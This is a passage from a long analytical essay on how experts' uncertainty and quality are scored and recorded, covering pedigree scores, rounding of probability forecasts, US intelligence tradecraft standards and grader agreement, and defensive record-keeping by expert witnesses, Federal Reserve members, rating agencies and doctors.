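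The criteria also overlap. Ciroth found that emissions from road transport in Canada had changed more over the years than emissions from shipping, presumably because road vehicles had changed more. Old data can be as good as new data if the technology hasn't changed. A figure from an outdated factory therefore loses marks twice, for its age and for its technology, and the formula adds the two penalties as if they were independent. The IPCC's scheme has a similar overlap, because consistency counts as part of the evidence and consistent studies tend to produce agreement among scientists.

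For anyone worried about tacit knowledge, a more serious objection is that sound judgments can score badly. A technician who has looked after pumps in unheated buildings for thirty years might say that about one in twenty seizes up each winter. If nobody has published anything about this, the estimate gets a 1 for data and close to 0 for acceptance by peers. A figure that a dozen papers have copied from the same doubtful source might score much higher. Rules that rely on published literature can leave out a real danger in this way, as happened when the IPCC's 2007 sea-level projections excluded some of the possible ice loss.

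The technician's low score is a fair description of what an outsider can check. Readers go wrong when they take "poorly documented" to mean "probably wrong" or, worse, "probably too high". A poor pedigree is a reason to widen the range in both directions. An extra criterion for practice and feedback, in line with Kahneman and Klein's conditions, would give the technician credit for those thirty winters of experience.

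Defenders of pedigree scores reply that critics take the numbers too seriously, and that the scores are meant to prompt discussion. If one panel member gives the data a 3 and another gives it a 1, they have to explain why, and one of them may know that the "field data" came from a single afternoon. Something similar happened in Weidema's test, where he traced why people had given different scores and rewrote the matrix and its instructions accordingly.

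The reply defends the use of pedigree scores in workshops well, but their use in databases poorly. Ciroth's report describes an attempt to examine more than 120,000 flows in one version of ecoinvent. No panel will discuss each of those, and the software uses the scores regardless. This is not purely a misuse by later users, because Funtowicz and Ravetz themselves helped to develop rules for carrying quality grades through calculations. If discussion is the benefit, a panel should also be able to throw the scores away afterwards and lose little. The studies here measured agreement between scorers, variation in data and the use of words, but none tested whether people who discussed a pedigree made better estimates.

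### False precision in both directions

If an expert can't tell 12% from 15%, "unlikely" may seem a more honest answer than a percentage. Researchers can test whether experts make such fine distinctions by rounding their forecasts and checking whether they become less accurate. If they don't, the extra digits didn't improve accuracy.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts from the same series of geopolitical tournaments as Chang's experiment and replaced each one with the value for its category. The categories matched common verbal scales, including the one that US intelligence agencies recommend. Accuracy consistently fell. The result didn't depend on very high or low probabilities, on short-term questions or on the choice of scoring rule. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy, which makes sense because their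 forecasts contained the most information.

If the right probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score gets worse by (q − p)². Suppose two events have chances of 5% and 20%, and an analyst calls both "very unlikely", which the reader takes as 12.5%. Each expected score gets worse by about 0.0056. A perfect forecaster would have expected scores of 0.0475 and 0.16 on these events, so the wording makes the first about 12% worse and the second about 3.5% worse, a modest loss that brings the analyst no benefit.

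An expert can give a precise number without being sure of it, for example by saying 7% and adding that an hour's reading might move the figure to 3% or 15%. An expert who says "unlikely" instead has left out the 7% and still hasn't said how uncertain it was. Friedman and colleagues' findings are therefore an argument against rounding off the estimate, but not against stating its uncertainty separately, as NUSAP does.

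It is unclear how far the result extends to rare catastrophes. The IPCC uses "exceptionally unlikely" for anything up to 1%, which covers both a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in 10,000 chance. That hundredfold difference matters to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention. But reading both as 0.5% worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.00002, which would be hard to detect even in a very large tournament. Coarse categories could therefore discard the most useful information about rare catastrophes, though nobody can show that experts have that information.

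Quality scores raise the opposite worry, because they tend to be reported with more digits than may be justified. Ciroth calculated one reliability factor as 1.608154055 and rounded it to 1.61, although his other source for the same factor had given 1.02. Friedman and colleagues' test would also work here, wherever the true values eventually become known. A researcher would group the scores into "good" and "poor" and check whether they predict errors any less well than the original scores. Until somebody does that for a given scheme, a reader has no reason to treat an estimate with an average pedigree score of 2.6 as better supported than one with 2.4.

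## Tests of tradecraft standards in intelligence analysis

US intelligence agencies grade whole reports, rather than single numbers, against the tradecraft standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The agencies had failed to foresee the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, and in October 2002 they wrongly reported that Iraq had continuing programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Several inquiries blamed the agencies' analysis, and in 2004 Congress passed a law that called for written standards and an official to monitor them. The new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the directive in 2007 and revised it in 2015.

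The law set a goal but did not specify how to reach it. In the CIA's *IRTPA Transforming Analysis*, the official who led the reform recalls a strong consensus that the agencies needed "to make and be seen to have made" significant changes. People who want to be seen to improve may also want to improve, but the audit rituals Power describes likewise arise from a need to reassure outsiders.

Scholars dispute whether poor analysis caused the failures. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) describe the case of Curve Ball, an informant whose claims were central to the case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The only US intelligence official who had met him warned the CIA that he might not be credible. A CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curve Ball had said, and that the people in power probably weren't very interested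 in whether he knew what he was talking about. A rule on describing sources could have informed readers of the official's doubts, but it couldn't have made them take those doubts seriously.

### The nine standards and how reviewers grade them

The directive now sets out these tradecraft standards:

| Standard | What the analyst has to do |
|---|---|
| Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods |
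| Uncertainty | Say how likely each major judgment is, how confident the analyst is, and why |
| Assumptions | Separate information from assumptions and judgments |
| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations and outcomes |
| Relevance | Address what the reader needs to know and what follows from it |
| Argument | Give a clear main message and support it with coherent reasoning |
| Change | Explain how the judgments differ from earlier ones or agree with them |
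| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments the information allows, and state them clearly |
| Visuals | Use charts, maps and other images where they help |

Some of ODNI's rules address problems that other schemes have had. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, so the IPCC's "likely, high confidence" would break the rule. They must also consider alternatives with particular care when an unlikely event could have a large impact.

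*How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes how an ODNI group grades intelligence reports. Each year the group takes a random sample of reports from across the agencies. Two graders separately score each report on each tradecraft standard, from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent), then discuss their scores until they agree. A third grader checks the result, and the group summarises its findings for Congress.

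The group normally does not grade accuracy because it is so hard to determine. The rating scale has an entry for accuracy, but its levels ("unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned") describe how an analyst stated a judgment, not whether it came true.

Individual agencies run similar reviews. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reports its scores only in aggregate, so its analysts have less reason to write defensively than they would if scores were tied to individuals. Reviews can become a formality. When Riehle took charge of counterintelligence analysis at the Defense Department in 2011, he found a review process that "was not serious and provided little usable data". He revived it, but it lapsed soon after he left.

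### Three assumptions

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman point out that this system improves analysis only if three things are true:

1. Different people who apply the standards to the same report reach similar grades.
2. Reports with high grades are well reasoned.
3. Well-reasoned reports make more accurate judgments.

Nobody outside the agencies had published a test of any of these. The researchers, funded by ODNI's research arm, tested the first two in a pair of experiments. They used a version of the official rating scale that left out the standard on explaining changes, because there were no earlier reports to compare with.

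People testing an online reasoning platform had written the reports in response to invented intelligence problems, which came with all the information needed to solve them. Members of the platform's research team, who knew the problems well, had also given each report an overall mark from 0 to 100, and Marcoci and colleagues treated the average mark as the report's true quality. This average is a reasonable benchmark for reasoning, though it still reflects the opinions of a group of colleagues.

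In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students graded 27 reports, with three students grading each report. They had about half an hour to read the scale and ask questions. The second experiment used 36 new students and 13 of the same reports. Before grading, the students spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, reading a practice report and agreeing on its grades.

The results also depended on how the researchers combined the grades into an overall score. One method added them up with equal weights. The other set minimum grades that a report had to reach on every standard to qualify for each overall level, with higher minimums for the standards the researchers considered more important. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

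| | No calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| ICC, equal weights | 0.29 (−0.33 to 0.65) | 0.61 (−0.10 to 0.89) |
| ICC, minimum grades | 0 (−1.61 to 0.32) | 0.49 (−0.44 to 0.86) |
| Correlation with expert marks, equal weights | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with expert marks, minimum grades | 0.26 | 0.51 |

By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one from 0.60 to 0.74 is good, so 45 minutes of practice seems to have moved the students from one to the other. But the interval around 0.61 still includes zero, because that figure comes from only ten reports. (Some students didn't turn up, which left three reports with two graders each.)

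The design may also have made the improvement in agreement look larger than it was. Marcoci and colleagues chose the 13 reports because students had disagreed about them most in the first experiment. Some of that disagreement was probably due to chance and would have shrunk on a second attempt even without training. Members of each practice group also went on to grade the same report. If a group had talked itself into being harsh, all its members would have marked their report down, which would have raised the ICC just as a real difference between reports would. The correlation with the expert marks is better evidence that practice helped, because a group's own habits would tend to lower it.

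Practice helped students agree more about uncertainty, alternatives, implications and visuals, but they still disagreed substantially about sources, accuracy and the logic of the argument. Those last three standards matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to believe a report.

### How weights change a grade

Suppose a grader rates a report "excellent" on every standard except uncertainty, where it gets "fair". With equal weights, the report scores 22 out of 24. Under the minimum grades, it falls to the lowest of the five overall levels, as does any report rated below "good" on uncertainty. If another grader rates it "good" on uncertainty, it scores 23 with equal weights and reaches the middle level under the minimum grades. This probably explains some of the lower agreement under the minimum grades, since graders who differ by one step on one standard can give very different overall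 ratings.

But adding up grades lets a report compensate for terrible logic with good charts and careful source notes, which few readers would accept. The experiments don't settle which method is better. When Marcoci and colleagues compared two graders per report across all 13 reports, minimum grades were slightly more reliable than added ones, with an ICC of 0.51 against 0.47. They didn't know how ODNI combines its grades. An agency that publishes an average score without the formula behind it omits something that can determine whether a report looks excellent or poor.

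### How many graders a report needs

Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, ran a larger study in which 15 people each graded the same 64 reports over four days. All had experience of marking essays, and they trained together for two hours on sample reports. Since everyone graded everything, a harsh group could no longer pass for a bad report. The researchers then worked out how reliable the average grade would be with different numbers of graders:

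| Graders | ICC of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

With one grader, only about 37% of the variation in scores came from differences between the reports. Averaging helps because one person's severity partly cancels another's leniency. If a single grader's ICC is r, a standard formula predicts the ICC for the average of k graders:

ICC = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

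For three graders and an r of 0.366, this gives 0.63, close to the 0.61 the researchers measured. The 2018 figures also describe averages of three graders. Working backwards from 0.61 gives about 0.34 for a single student after calibration, so the two studies agree well.

Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three graders per report. ODNI already uses three, but they discuss their grades instead of averaging independent ones. Discussion might catch mistakes that averaging would keep, or it might let the most senior person decide. Professional graders may be more consistent than essay markers, but real reports are harder to grade than answers to self-contained puzzles.

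Dropping the standard on visuals raised the ICC for three graders from 0.61 to 0.76, nearly as much as doubling the number of graders. An institution with a limited budget might therefore do better to remove a vague criterion than to hire more reviewers. But visuals mattered little in these problems and might matter more in a report on troop movements.

The graders' comments afterwards are direct evidence of box-ticking by reviewers. One said that the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the author had done it badly. Others complained that an analyst who stated a probability without explaining it got a "fair", while one who tried to explain it and made a mistake lost marks. Under that rule, a cautious analyst does best to explain as little as possible. The researchers worry that this could discourage analysts from taking sensible risks. They didn't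 observe anyone writing reports to please graders, though, so the effect on authors is a guess.

In the 2018 paper, sets of three experts who each gave one overall mark had an average ICC of 0.79, higher than the students reached with a detailed scale. Supporters of tacit knowledge could also cite this result, but the experts had spent a long time reading and discussing the problems, so it isn't a fair comparison of intuition with a rubric. It does suggest that knowing the subject may matter more than having a rubric. DIA picks reviewers from outside the division that wrote the report, which protects their independence but means they may not be experts on its topic.

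### Whether better tradecraft means better judgments

Neither experiment in the 2018 paper tested whether well-reasoned reports are more accurate, and no published study appears to have tested this since. Marcoci and colleagues cite the historian Richard Immerman's remark that a few studies seemed to link outstanding tradecraft with accuracy, but Marcoci's team had no access to those studies. Riehle (2025) thinks the standards may make accuracy more likely but asks how anyone could be sure. The closest substitute for a direct test is Chang's tournament, where raters used different criteria and their ratings were only weakly related to accuracy.

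Agencies have tried to measure accuracy alone since the 1950s. In 1951 a British committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions and classed 25 as correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". Its reviewers admitted that they had worded some judgments vaguely enough to allow a wide margin of error. The committee had also missed the Berlin blockade and the North Korean invasion of the South, but the tally didn't include these failures because there were no assessments to mark wrong. A correct warning can also look like an error if a government acts on it and prevents the event.

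Despite these obstacles, some forecasts can be checked. Riehle describes a Canadian study by Mandel and Barnes in which 80% of analysts' forecasts were clear enough to check, and those forecasts were very accurate. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* offers a way to score forecasts that analysts expressed only in words. In ten unclassified or declassified products scored this way, events described in more certain language happened more often.

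ODNI has collected scores for both the accuracy of reports and their compliance with the other standards. According to a declassified 2016 review that Riehle cites, 87% of the intelligence community's judgments about the future were accurate when tested, compared with about 56% for the Office of Naval Intelligence. The reviewers rated 45% of all judgments "unclear". They assessed accuracy separately from the other standards, so these figures don't show whether reports that scored better on those standards were right more often. The next step would be to match the two sets of scores report by report, though even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the standards had caused the accuracy. To find that out, an agency would have to apply the standards to some randomly chosen teams before others.

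Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, suspect that some accepted practices make judgments worse. They mainly criticize structured analytic techniques, step-by-step exercises meant to counter bias, which they take the directive to require. Richards Heuer, who devised a popular technique of this kind, said in 2010 that he would be inclined to stick with his common sense if a test of the technique didn't reproduce exactly how agencies used it. In a later experiment, analysts trained in Heuer's technique gave less coherent probabilities than untrained analysts when a possibility was split into parts.

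Mandel and Tetlock also worry about constant warnings against overconfidence, because several studies found that analysts were already underconfident. If so, a standard that rewards analysts for explaining every uncertainty could make them even more underconfident, though this effect of the directive is only a hypothesis. Mandel and Tetlock's remedies include averaging several analysts' estimates and adjusting the results for known biases, which an agency can do without asking anyone to write more.

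Borek (2017) reports in a dissertation that intelligence failures hadn't become less frequent a decade after the reform. This is only weak evidence against the standards, because major failures are rare, people disagree about what qualifies as one, and the world may have become harder to predict.

### Compliance, relevance and insight

The intelligence scholar John Gentry is one of the directive's strongest critics. According to Marcoci and colleagues, he argues that analysts were already following most of the standards, that the standards are too broad to teach them anything, and that the real trouble lay with leaders and organisations. Yet he found that the officials he interviewed generally liked the reforms, and that younger analysts were the most enthusiastic. Mark Lowenthal, a former senior CIA official, considers most of the standards common sense. He and another CIA veteran write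 in *Is U.S. Intelligence Analysis as Good as It Gets?* (Lowenthal and Marks, 2015) that standards set by law "will have no effect on the analysts".

The low agreement among untrained students is some evidence against the common-sense objection, as Marcoci and colleagues argue. But people can agree that arguments should be logical and still disagree about whether a particular argument is logical.

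Other critics think the standards have too much effect. Riehle quotes Josh Kerbel, who fears that compliance will become the "be-all, end-all" of quality and leave less room for creative thinking. He also quotes Tim van Gelder, a member of the team behind the reasoning platform, who warns that a tired or bored grader may check for superficial signs of adherence. The standards are unlikely to both change nothing and stifle creativity in the same analysts. Experienced analysts might ignore them while newcomers learn to write for the grader, but nobody seems to have compared the two groups' work.

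War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* makes a third complaint, that compliance distracts agencies from their readers. Riehle gives an example from before the directive. In October 1990 a US estimate correctly predicted that Yugoslavia would break up, with violence between its peoples. He thinks it would have met most of the standards well, yet it had little influence on policy. Officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union, and two of the most senior considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia and didn't want to believe the estimate. It also concluded that the US and its allies could do little to keep the country together. An analyst can respond to that last problem by looking for options, but can't do much about officials' preoccupations or their unwillingness to believe a prediction.

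On the other side, Robert Cardillo, then head of analysis at DIA, wrote in 2010 that the directive "injects rigor into our processes and products" and that reviews showed DIA's reports steadily improving. Those reviews graded reports against the directive's own standards, and one would expect grades to rise once analysts learned what reviewers looked for. The reasoning may have improved as well, but the grades alone can't establish that.

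Marcoci and colleagues also draw a favourable conclusion, accepting that reform can bring only marginal improvements and writing that the directive "has delivered at least that". Their experiments don't support this, because they compared graders with one another and with experts, but never compared reports written with the standards to reports written without them. The experiments do support the narrower but still useful conclusion that people can learn to apply the standards fairly consistently if several of them grade each report.

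### Proposals and pressures in 2026

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, online by May 2026, argued for revising the standards. It warns that tradecraft could become a "performative" exercise and complains that relevance comes fifth of nine standards, on the sixth page of an eight-page document. But the order of a list is weak evidence of what an agency values, and DIA's own checklist includes a "so what" among a report's critical features.

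The article's other proposals would mostly add to the record. Analysts who use AI would document the data they gave it, their prompts and why they chose the model. They would also use AI to test many alternative explanations, which used to take too long. Agencies would write standards for dashboards and interactive graphics, because a polished image can suggest more certainty than the underlying intelligence supports. These changes would help readers trace an AI-assisted judgment. But a longer list of required entries could also make the performance worse, unless agencies remove some of the old ones.

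More grading would need more staff, and ODNI is losing staff. In July, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* that the acting intelligence chief was cutting the office's staff by 30%. If the cuts reach the group that grades reports, it may struggle to keep assigning three people to each report. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that intelligence officers are learning from firings and revoked security clearances that only silence will protect their jobs. ODNI's reviewers sample finished reports, so their grades wouldn't show whether analysts had stopped writing some reports.

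## What experts do when their records can be used against them

Finished reports don't show what experts decided not to write. But when a new rule suddenly makes experts' records more dangerous to them, researchers can compare what the experts did before and after. The US federal courts and the Federal Reserve each went through such a change in 1993.

### Expert witnesses

In a US civil case, each side usually hires its own experts. Before the trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses, a process called discovery. The federal *Rules of Civil Procedure* require most hired experts to sign a written report that gives every opinion they will express, with the basis and reasons for it. The report also lists their pay for the case and the other cases in which they have recently testified. The opposing lawyer reads the report closely for ways to discredit the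 expert in front of a jury.

When the courts introduced the report in 1993, experts had to disclose the "data or other information" they had considered. Many courts took this to cover every draft and every message between an expert and the lawyer who hired them. If an expert called a cause "possible" in the second draft and "probable" in the final report, the opposing lawyer could ask why.

Wright (2011), in *Expert Discovery Returns to the Past*, describes how lawyers gave experts their views by phone or in person, so that no record existed, and avoided printing or circulating drafts. They often also hired a consulting expert who would not testify and whom they could talk to freely. Opposing lawyers spent their time asking about conversations over lunch, how many drafts there had been, and whether anyone had destroyed them.

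The committee responsible for the rules heard similar complaints. In a note on its 2010 amendment, printed with the *Rules of Civil Procedure*, it wrote that costs had risen and that lawyers had become guarded with their own experts. It added that experts had adopted strategies that protect them from discovery "but also interfere with their work". Writing as little as possible in this way is the simplest form of defensive documentation.

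Hiring two experts can also let a lawyer select which opinion the jury hears. One side usually can't obtain the opinions of an expert whom the other side doesn't plan to call. A lawyer could therefore show a weak case to a consulting expert, hear a frank account of its flaws, and choose someone more sympathetic for the trial. The jury would get a full evidence record from the expert who testified but wouldn't hear the consultant's doubts. Lawyers could do this under any version of the rule, but the 1993 version gave them another reason to hire the second expert.

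The 2010 amendment protects drafts and most communications between lawyers and the experts they hire. The exceptions are messages about the expert's pay, facts or data from the lawyer that the expert considered, and assumptions from the lawyer that the expert relied on. Experts must still disclose all facts and data they considered, including any they decided not to use. Notes of their own tests remain open to discovery, and the other side can still ask experts why they didn't try a different method.

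A side that calls a witness nobody hired to give an opinion, such as a doctor who treated the injured person, only has to provide a summary of the witness's opinions and the supporting facts. The committee also told courts not to demand too much detail in these summaries, because such witnesses may be less responsive to lawyers' requests than hired ones.

### The case for exposing drafts

Easton (2009), a law professor who had written a book on cross-examining experts, opposed protecting drafts in a letter to the committee, *Proposed amendments to Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. He pointed out that paying an ordinary witness thousands of dollars is a crime, while paying an expert that much is normal. The lawyer who pays also chooses which facts the expert sees, and can dismiss an expert who reaches an unwelcome conclusion. In one case from the 1980s, a lawyer wrote an expert's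 entire report and asked the expert to have it retyped on the expert's letterhead.

Suppose two cars collide head-on, and each side's expert places the collision on their own client's side of the road, implying that the other driver crossed over. At least one expert is wrong, but both have impressive qualifications and the jurors can't redo the analysis. It would help the jurors to know that one expert had received all the evidence and worked independently, while the other had received selected evidence and a strong hint. Easton argued that jurors learn this only from cross-examination, and that trial lawyers who can't see the drafts beforehand won't ask about it, because they avoid questions they don't already know the answer to.

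Easton was right that a draft can show influence that isn't visible in the final report. But if Wright's account is accurate, careful lawyers had already learned from the 1993 rule not to leave such drafts behind, so the rule would mostly have caught careless lawyers. The opposing lawyer could still ask the expert under oath about phone calls, but would have to rely on the expert's memory and honesty.

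Protecting drafts encourages different tricks. Wright warned that a lawyer might have an expert forward every internal note so that the notes would count as protected communications, or might slip facts to the expert inside a draft report. He thought neither trick should work under the new rule, but expected disputes about where the protection ended.

All of this evidence comes from people describing their own profession. Lawyers have reasons to prefer secrecy whether or not it improves testimony, and the committee's note includes no count of drafts or consulting experts before and after either change. Wright's account of what lawyers did is fairly credible, since he accepts that there were valid reasons for the 1993 rule, but it can't show whether experts' opinions became less accurate when they stopped writing drafts.

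### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Reserve's case is better documented because its records include what people said when they thought no outsider would ever know. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has 19 members when full: seven governors based in Washington and twelve presidents of regional banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones.

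Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, had told Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether members became less willing to disagree. At each meeting, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded, and those with a vote then cast it. Meade and Stasavage used a record of whether each member had voiced disagreement at meetings from 1989 to 1997. Members were less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, even allowing for economic conditions and inflation forecasts.

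Formal votes had been public all along, and Meade and Stasavage found that releasing the transcripts didn't affect them. This supports their explanation, because if members had simply started to agree more, dissenting votes might have fallen too. It isn't decisive, though, since dissenting votes were already too rare to fall much.

Hansen and colleagues point out other weaknesses in simply comparing the years before and after 1993. The economy was changing, new members with more academic backgrounds were joining, and the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interjections. The researchers therefore also compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. According to the career-concerns model, newcomers have more reputation to gain or lose, so publication should affect them more. Anything that affected everyone at a meeting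 equally, such as news of a recession, would not distort this comparison.

They studied the 19 people who were on the committee when the news broke, covering four years on either side. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and measured what each person talked about with a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. They also separated the discussion of the economy, which members prepared for in advance, from the discussion of interest rates, in which members had to react to Greenspan's proposal.

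The table gives changes as a percentage of the average before November 1993. The last two columns show how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years of Federal Reserve experience.

| | All members, economy | All members, interest rates | Newcomers' extra change, economy | Newcomers' extra change, interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% (borderline) | +30% | No clear change | No clear change |
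| Statements | No clear change | −16% | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29% | No clear change | −52% |
| Numbers | +53% | +45% | +48% | +78% |

After 1993, members made fewer but longer statements about interest rates, asked fewer questions and quoted many more figures. Their discussions became more like a series of prepared speeches, and new members withdrew the most from the back-and-forth.

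Newcomers also covered a narrower range of subjects when discussing interest rates. Using the topics that members discussed, Hansen and colleagues estimated that newcomers' probability of going along with Greenspan rose by 3.5% relative to veterans. When the researchers instead used the earlier record of voiced disagreement, the difference was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. So the evidence that publication made newcomers quieter is stronger than the evidence that it made them more likely to go along with Greenspan.

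### Preparation or decoration

In the discussion of the economy, newcomers raised subjects that their colleagues hadn't and quoted more numbers. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the newcomers were preparing more between meetings. But a member might also add figures to a speech just to look well prepared, which would be a form of box-ticking.

To find out whether the newcomers were contributing anything useful, the researchers measured each member's influence by how well the subjects that member raised predicted what others talked about later. Newcomers' influence rose relative to veterans' on most versions of this measure, including their influence on Greenspan. The significant increases ranged from about 1% to 12%. Experienced colleagues would have had little reason to take up subjects that newcomers raised only for show. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit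 of extra preparation was larger than the loss from conformity, but they don't claim that monetary policy improved as a result.

Hansen and colleagues also checked whether newcomers had already been changing before 1993, by repeating the analysis on earlier meetings as if the rule had changed in October 1990. This should have produced no effects, and the only significant result was for the number of words in the discussion of interest rates, which hadn't shown a clear effect in the real analysis. But the estimate for newcomers' extra use of numbers when discussing the economy was 47.5%, almost the same as the 48% after the real change. They treat it as noise because it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. That may be right, but the similar estimate makes the count of numbers weaker evidence of extra preparation than it appears from the table.

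### Whether the committee got better at its job

In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to estimate how often members recommended the right policy, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Governors disagreed with the chair 29% of the time before the change, and their rate fell by about ten percentage points after it. The regional presidents' rate fell much less.

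Members may have disagreed less without holding back useful information. Some generally prefer low interest rates and others high ones, whatever the state of the economy. If they expect outsiders to read what they say, they may set these preferences aside to look competent and unbiased. Iaryczower and colleagues built a statistical model that separates each member's information, policy preference and concern for reputation. They estimate that concern for reputation did more good than harm, and that publication made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall. Publication helped in recessions but led to more mistakes in booms.

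This is the most direct evidence available on whether publication improved judgment, but it depends on the model. Nobody knows which interest rates the committee should have chosen, so Iaryczower and colleagues had to infer from economic conditions and the pattern of members' recommendations whether higher or lower rates were appropriate at each meeting. They also didn't model the extra preparation that Hansen and colleagues consider the main benefit.

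*How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy* (Calomiris and Mamaysky, 2020) describes a study by Cannon, which found that the tone of governors' remarks moved with the economy before 1993 but against it afterwards. The regional presidents' remarks continued to predict how the economy would do. Calomiris and Mamaysky take this as a sign that governors deliberately made their statements less meaningful.

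They also say that governors negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meetings, and cite the formal votes as evidence. Governors cast 204 of the 373 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993, but only 4 of the 76 from 1994 to 2013. The publication of transcripts can't easily explain that drop, because the votes were public throughout. Lacker (2024) adds that regional presidents began to dissent frequently again during and after the recession of 2007–2009, when the Federal Reserve was still publishing transcripts. So publication doesn't always suppress open dissent, and something else probably contributed to the drop in governors' dissents.

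Some debate may still have moved out of the meetings. Hansen and colleagues quote a former governor who recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Their main results became stronger when they left the governors out, so these visits probably don't account for the changes they found. But private visits, like a lawyer's phone calls to an expert, leave no record, so researchers can't count them.

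Federal Reserve staff are defensive in a different way when they forecast the economy. They write a text to accompany their numerical forecasts, and the Federal Reserve publishes both after a delay. Sharpe, Sinha and Hollrah found that information in the text could have made the numbers more accurate. Researchers at the Federal Reserve told Calomiris and Mamaysky that the staff avoid sudden changes to a forecast because these would look like admitting they had missed something earlier. The staff were more candid in the text than in the numbers, so someone who received only the numbers would have missed information that the forecasters had.

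### Credit ratings and medical notes

Fear of blame can also make experts exaggerate a danger. Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. They gave high ratings to many bad investments before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 made it easier for investors to sue them. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang's *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015) compared corporate bond ratings from before and after the law. It found that the agencies then gave lower ratings and more false warnings, meaning poor ratings for companies that didn't go on to default. Their downgrades also became less informative to investors.

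The effects were stronger in industries where the two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, faced less competition from Fitch and so had more reason to protect their reputations. Dimitrov and colleagues checked that the business cycle didn't explain the results, and they conclude that the agencies were protecting themselves instead of improving their analysis. But the crisis had damaged the agencies' reputations shortly before the law passed, which may explain some of their caution.

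The law also had an unusually clear selection effect, because the agencies went on rating bonds but kept their ratings out of the official documents for bond sales, where the ratings carried the most legal responsibility. The law exposed the agencies to liability as experts if a borrower quoted their rating in those documents, so they refused to let borrowers do it. The rules for some asset-backed bonds required the documents to include a rating, and sales stalled until the regulator let borrowers leave it out.

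Doctors can't refuse to keep records, and their notes have grown longer. In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade at an Academic Medical Center* (2021), Adam Rule and colleagues analysed 2.7 million notes from one US institution. The median length rose from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, and the share of a typical note that repeated earlier text rose from 48% to 59%. By 2018, doctors typed only about 29% of the text, and the rest came from templates or copying.

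Some repetition is reasonable, because a patient with diabetes will still have it at the next visit. But it gives a colleague looking for a new symptom more old text to search through. Fear of lawsuits may explain part of the growth, as may insurers' demands for evidence that a visit was worth its price and software that makes copying almost effortless. Rule's team measured the growth of the notes without separating these causes, so their results are stronger evidence that notes have become bloated than that doctors are writing defensively.

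### Who can punish, and when

The people in these four cases faced different readers and different penalties:

| Experts | Who can use the record against them | When | Possible penalty | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert witnesses, 1993–2010 | The opposing lawyer | Before and during the trial | Losing credibility with the jury | Fewer written drafts and messages |
| Federal Reserve committee members | The public and future employers | After five years | A worse reputation | Fewer questions, more figures |
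| Credit-rating agencies after 2010 | Investors and courts | After a loss | Lawsuits and a worse reputation | Lower ratings, more false warnings |
| Doctors | Insurers, patients and courts | Any time | Refused payment or a lawsuit | Longer notes with more copying |

Experts seem to have protected themselves in different ways depending on which records they could avoid creating. Lawyers and expert witnesses could do without drafts, so they stopped writing them. Committee members couldn't avoid being taped, so they changed what they said. Doctors have to write something at every visit and can add text with little effort, so they write more.

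Defensive experts may overstate a danger or understate it, probably depending on which mistake draws the most blame. A rating agency has a reason to overstate risk, because missing a default is likely to anger investors, while being too pessimistic about a sound company causes less trouble. Junior committee members have a reason to stay quiet, because they look foolish alone if they challenge the chair and turn out to be wrong.

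Delaying the release of records doesn't remove the pressure, since the committee's newcomers changed their behaviour even though nobody outside would read their words for five years. A longer delay might help, but these cases can't show how much. Because they differ in readers, timing and penalties, comparing them can suggest which of these matters but can't isolate the effect of any one.

The Bank of England has tried to keep the benefits of publication while protecting debate. Its interest-rate committee came to hold an open discussion on the first day of each meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 it committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting. Hansen and colleagues support this arrangement because it gives members an incentive to prepare their statements well but still lets them try out half-formed ideas the day before.

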